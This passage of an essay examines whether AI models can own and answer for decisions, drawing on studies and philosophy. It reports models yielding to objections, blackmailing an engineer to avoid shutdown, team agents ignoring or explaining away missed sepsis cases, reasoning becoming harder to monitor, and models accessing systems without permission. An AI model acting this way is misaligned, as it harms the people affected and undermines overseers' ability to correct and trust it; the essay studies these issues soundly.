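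A decider's response to disagreement is more revealing. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed their answers. The models abandoned a correct answer in about 15 per cent of cases and corrected a wrong one in about 44 per cent. These figures are hard to compare because they depend on how many answers were initially right. The developers have also since replaced all three models. Correcting a mistake is good, but a model that gives way to good and bad objections alike is responding to the disagreement rather than to the argument. People do this too. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants went along with a group's plainly wrong answer about a third of the time.

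### Values in new situations

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train such behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The first attempt used about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation, but misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

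In the most efficient training material, a person with an ethical problem asked for advice and the AI gave a careful answer. The AI itself was never in the dilemma, yet after this training the model's own misbehaviour fell to about zero. The material contained roughly a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of examples that resembled the tests. The model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

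The advice result is the best evidence here that a model can hold something like a principle. In the experiments, the trained models passed up an effective way to reach their goal because it was wrong. Pearce told Bonderud that AI cannot deal with ethical dilemmas because it looks for the most efficient path, not the most ethical one, but these experiments make that hard to maintain as a general claim.

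Kutasov and colleagues also report two findings that count against ownership. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on documents about Claude's values also gave different answers when asked what they believed and what Claude believed, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference. An officer who was honest only when people used her own name would not value honesty. A model might have an excuse that she lacks if it treats the other name as a role in a story, but a benefits agency would want it to be honest under any name the agency gave it.

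Other attempts have been less successful. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about AI systems behaving badly or well. The documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in situations like the ones they described, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, whether the model had read about good or bad behaviour made little difference. OpenAI calls these early results, and they concern one model.

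Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the advice experiment, in which one method worked on a limited set of tests. But by then Anthropic had used the methods that Kutasov and colleagues describe on every main model since Claude Opus 4.5, so those methods evidently had not solved the problem.

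Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude and says that Claude may not always live up to them. Even if those values carried over perfectly, they would have come from Anthropic, so one could say that Claude's decisions express Anthropic's judgement, much as the ranking of job applicants expressed the judgement of whoever set the weights. The obvious reply is that we still call the benefit officer's values hers, although she got them from her parents, her teachers and the agency's training course.

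The difference is that she can come to reject what they taught her, and nobody can quickly rewrite her values, whereas a company can retrain or replace a model. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) compares the values Claude expresses in 300,000 conversations, such as whether it leans towards emotional warmth or rigour. It explains that each model reflects a slightly different approach to training its character. An agency that upgraded its system might therefore change how much pain it expects claimants to tolerate, without anyone there having decided to.

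### When several agents share the work

An agency might also divide a case among several AI agents, with one reading the medical file and another checking the claimant's income. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested how such teams handle a conflict between safety and money. They asked Claude models to write a program that would choose which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases for an average of no more than $1,000 a patient.

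Nobody could meet both the detection requirement and the cost limit. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating 27 patients and discharging the other 73 cost 27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500 = $144,500, or $1,445 a patient, and that was the minimum. The model had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money, and its instructions described a missed case as fatal.

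Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With the two least capable models, the gaps were only about 1 and 5 points. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and to discover that it was missing sepsis cases. When they discovered this, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. They explained less in a second task, recommending news articles, where the gaps were 17 points or less.

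The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. They also treat the single agent's choice as the standard, though it is debatable how much money a hospital should spend to catch one more case.

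All nine agents had the same training, but whether they acted on a concern for patients depended on whose job it was. That is weak ownership by the standard of the officer who stands by her values. People show the same weakness, and Srinivasan and colleagues compare it with research on bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Aviation law addresses it by making one pilot responsible for the whole flight. Giving an agent a similar role doesn't mean it owns the decision, but it makes it more likely that one of the agents will check.

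On this evidence, current models can apply a principle to cases they never trained on, which is part of owning a decision. It is much less clear whether they would stand by a decision, because a new name, a different role or an upgrade can change what they do.

### Calling a model to account

When Kun applies information, discussion and consequences to AI, the forum usually questions the people responsible for the system. His example of accountability done well is a 2020 audit of pymetrics, whose software screened job applicants. The company had committed to following the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. For instance, if 50 per cent of men pass the screening, at least 40 per cent of women should.

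The auditors examined the code with help from the company's employees and concluded that it had passed. They had agreed to give the company 30 days to deal with any bad findings before publishing them. The employees answered questions about the software, which had the same role as the books in a financial audit.

In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what software would need to do to account for its own conduct. An agent would have to work out beforehand what records to keep. When somebody called it to account, it would have to explain its conduct, defend it or point to mitigating circumstances, and then change how it works if the forum required that. They present this as a research plan, not as something current systems can do.

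A language model can already perform some of the outward steps of answering for a decision. Suppose a model refused the warehouse worker's claim and the tribunal wants to question it. The agency can hand over every word the model received and wrote, which is a better record than the officer's memory. But the model's account of its reasons may not reflect how it reached the decision, and newer models may be harder to check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model.

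The model can also answer the tribunal's questions for as long as anyone asks them. But if the judge remarks that the refusal seems harsh, the model may agree, and she will not know whether she persuaded it or only pressured it. She can test this by raising a poor objection with a fresh copy and seeing whether it gives way just as readily.

The fresh copy knows only what is in the file about the case. In that respect, it is more like a colleague who has taken over the officer's cases than the officer who made the decision. The tribunal may not mind, since a copy of the same version would probably have made the same decision.

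The tribunal can then replace the refusal with a grant, although nothing happens to the model.

### What a sanction could do

Cranefield and Oren take four remedies from research on public services: changing the decision, providing compensation, guaranteeing that the mistake will not happen again, and imposing sanctions on whoever was responsible.

Compensation has to come from somebody with money, which for now means a company, an agency or an insurer. Software may do better than people at preventing a repetition. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude retrained other models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including violations of privacy. The models improved on the tests for all ten without becoming less capable. An agency can also install a corrected model everywhere at once, while a lesson that one officer learns may never reach her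 colleagues. But Kutasov and colleagues found that training can stop a fault from appearing in tests while leaving it in place elsewhere. A regulator should therefore test the corrected model on cases its developers have not seen.

Sanctions are hard to apply to a current AI system. A penalty deters an officer because she knows about it in advance, wants to avoid it and can do so by taking care. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational software agent to respond in a similar way, by putting more effort into the goals it has to answer for. That may be true of software designed to maximise a score, but it is less obviously true of a language model. Models do sometimes act as though they had something to lose, but in the blackmail tests the threat of being shut down led some of them to act against the person in charge rather than take more care.

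It is also hard to say what the sanction would fall on. If the agency deletes the copy that refused the worker's claim, a thousand others keep working. If it resets that copy, nothing remains that could regret the refusal. If it withdraws the model altogether, the agency and its supplier bear the consequences. Withdrawal may still be useful, because they can decide to test the next model more carefully. Kun thinks the aim of accountability is better conduct in future and puts updates to the AI at the end of the process. An update can improve conduct without hurting anything.

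When AI systems have caused trouble, their makers have answered for it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had accessed real computer systems without permission during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a similar one that a British government institute reported, to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company described changes it had made and planned an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models. But it chose the changes itself, whereas a forum in Bovens's sense would have had the power to judge whether they were enough.

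The first premise of the 1979 argument is therefore still true if it means that a computer cannot bear a penalty as an official can, but false if it means that nobody can examine, overturn or correct its decisions.

### Whether a decider must be able to suffer

Some philosophers think the missing penalty matters more than this. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers did not intend the attack and its commander did not order it, so Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame them. He argues that nobody can hold the weapon responsible either, because a responsible agent must be a fit target for punishment, and the weapon cannot suffer. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, since somebody must be responsible for deaths in war.

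One can accept what Sparrow says about the weapon and still blame the commander. He could not predict this particular attack, but he knew the weapon's attacks were unpredictable to him and could have chosen not to use it. An agency that installs a system it cannot check is in a similar position. This argument is weaker when people have taken every reasonable precaution. If a prescribing system is safer than doctors and still harms 20 patients, perhaps nobody deserves punishment, but that doesn't mean it was wrong to use it.

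Bryson, in *AI & Global Governance*, agrees that the law deters people because they suffer when they lose status, liberty or property. Writing in 2018, Bryson thought nobody could build an AI system that such losses would deter in the same way. But Bryson notes that after fatal crashes involving driverless cars, the public learned within a week what the car had detected and why it had acted as it did, and the manufacturers had to answer for it. On this view, good records and a liable company can provide accountability without the machine having to feel anything.

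Carissa Véliz makes a more basic objection in *Moral Zombies* (2021). She argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they are not sentient. Someone who has been in pain knows what is bad about causing it. On her view, a model could predict that a refusal would leave the warehouse worker in distress without grasping why that counts against refusing. If she is right, a model can neither own a decision nor answer for it, however consistent its answers are.

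Véliz's critics can point to people born unable to feel physical pain, who can still learn that burns hurt others and are to blame if they burn somebody on purpose. Véliz could answer that such people know fear and grief, so they have some experience to reason from. A critic might then say that a decider only has to recognise moral reasons and act on them, whether or not it feels their force. The advice experiment slightly supports this reply, since training a model to explain what was wrong with an action also changed what it did. The model's dependence on its name supports Véliz, because one might expect that if the reasons meant nothing to it.

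### Companies have no feelings either

Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) approaches the question through companies. A company has no feelings of its own, yet courts and the public hold it responsible for what it does. List thinks this can be more than a convenient fiction, because an organisation can reach judgements that are not simply those of its members. Suppose three directors vote on whether to close a factory:

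| | The fumes are dangerous | If they are dangerous, the factory should close | The factory should close |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three directors oppose closing the factory, even though a majority accepts each reason for closing it. To stay consistent, the board might adopt a rule that the votes on the reasons decide the outcome. The factory would then close, and the company could give its reasons, but only one director would accept all of them.

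On List's account, an agent can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and controls which one it takes. These conditions don't include feelings, so an AI system could in principle meet them. He thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers have built them to function as moral agents or somebody has arranged to take on the liability.

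The comparison runs into difficulty because a company answers through people. When a court fines it, the shareholders lose money and the managers fear for their jobs. A director can appear before a tribunal, explain what went wrong and apologise. If nobody in the company could suffer a loss, a fine would only move money between accounts. List could reply that people's feelings explain why fines work on companies, not why companies are responsible, and that software might learn to respond to judgements in some other way. That is possible, but the current evidence is discouraging. A model whose concern for patients depends on its place in a team does not yet reliably meet List's requirement of being able to judge the options.

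### Making an AI system a legal person

The law could treat an AI system as a person without deciding whether it is a moral agent, as it does with companies. The system could then hold money or insurance and pay the people it harmed, so those people would not have to find out which engineer made the mistake.

Catholic World News reported that on 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Bryson makes a similar point about money, calling AI legal persons "the ultimate shell company". In an invented example, a lender turns its scoring system into a legal person, gives it €100,000 and keeps the profits. The system wrongs 5,000 borrowers and owes each of them €1,000. They can recover only €20 each from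 its funds, and the lender owes them nothing.

Supporters of personhood can reply that different terms would fix this fault. Parliament could require the system to carry enough insurance, or make the lender pay whatever the system could not. Courts already make owners pay in some cases where they have misused a company to escape their debts. These safeguards would answer much of the Pope's objection, because the lender could no longer use its software to avoid responsibility. They would also remove most of the reason for making the software a person, since the borrowers could claim directly from the lender or its insurer.

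Personhood would be more useful if nobody else could be made to answer for the system, for example because its maker had gone bankrupt and anonymous users were still running copies. A fund in the system's own name might then be the only source of compensation for its victims. But somebody would have had to pay into that fund before the maker went bankrupt, and a law that can force a company to do that can also force it to buy insurance. Albania's Constitutional Court kept ministers and officials responsible without creating a new kind of legal person, by holding that Diella could not take over any of their powers.
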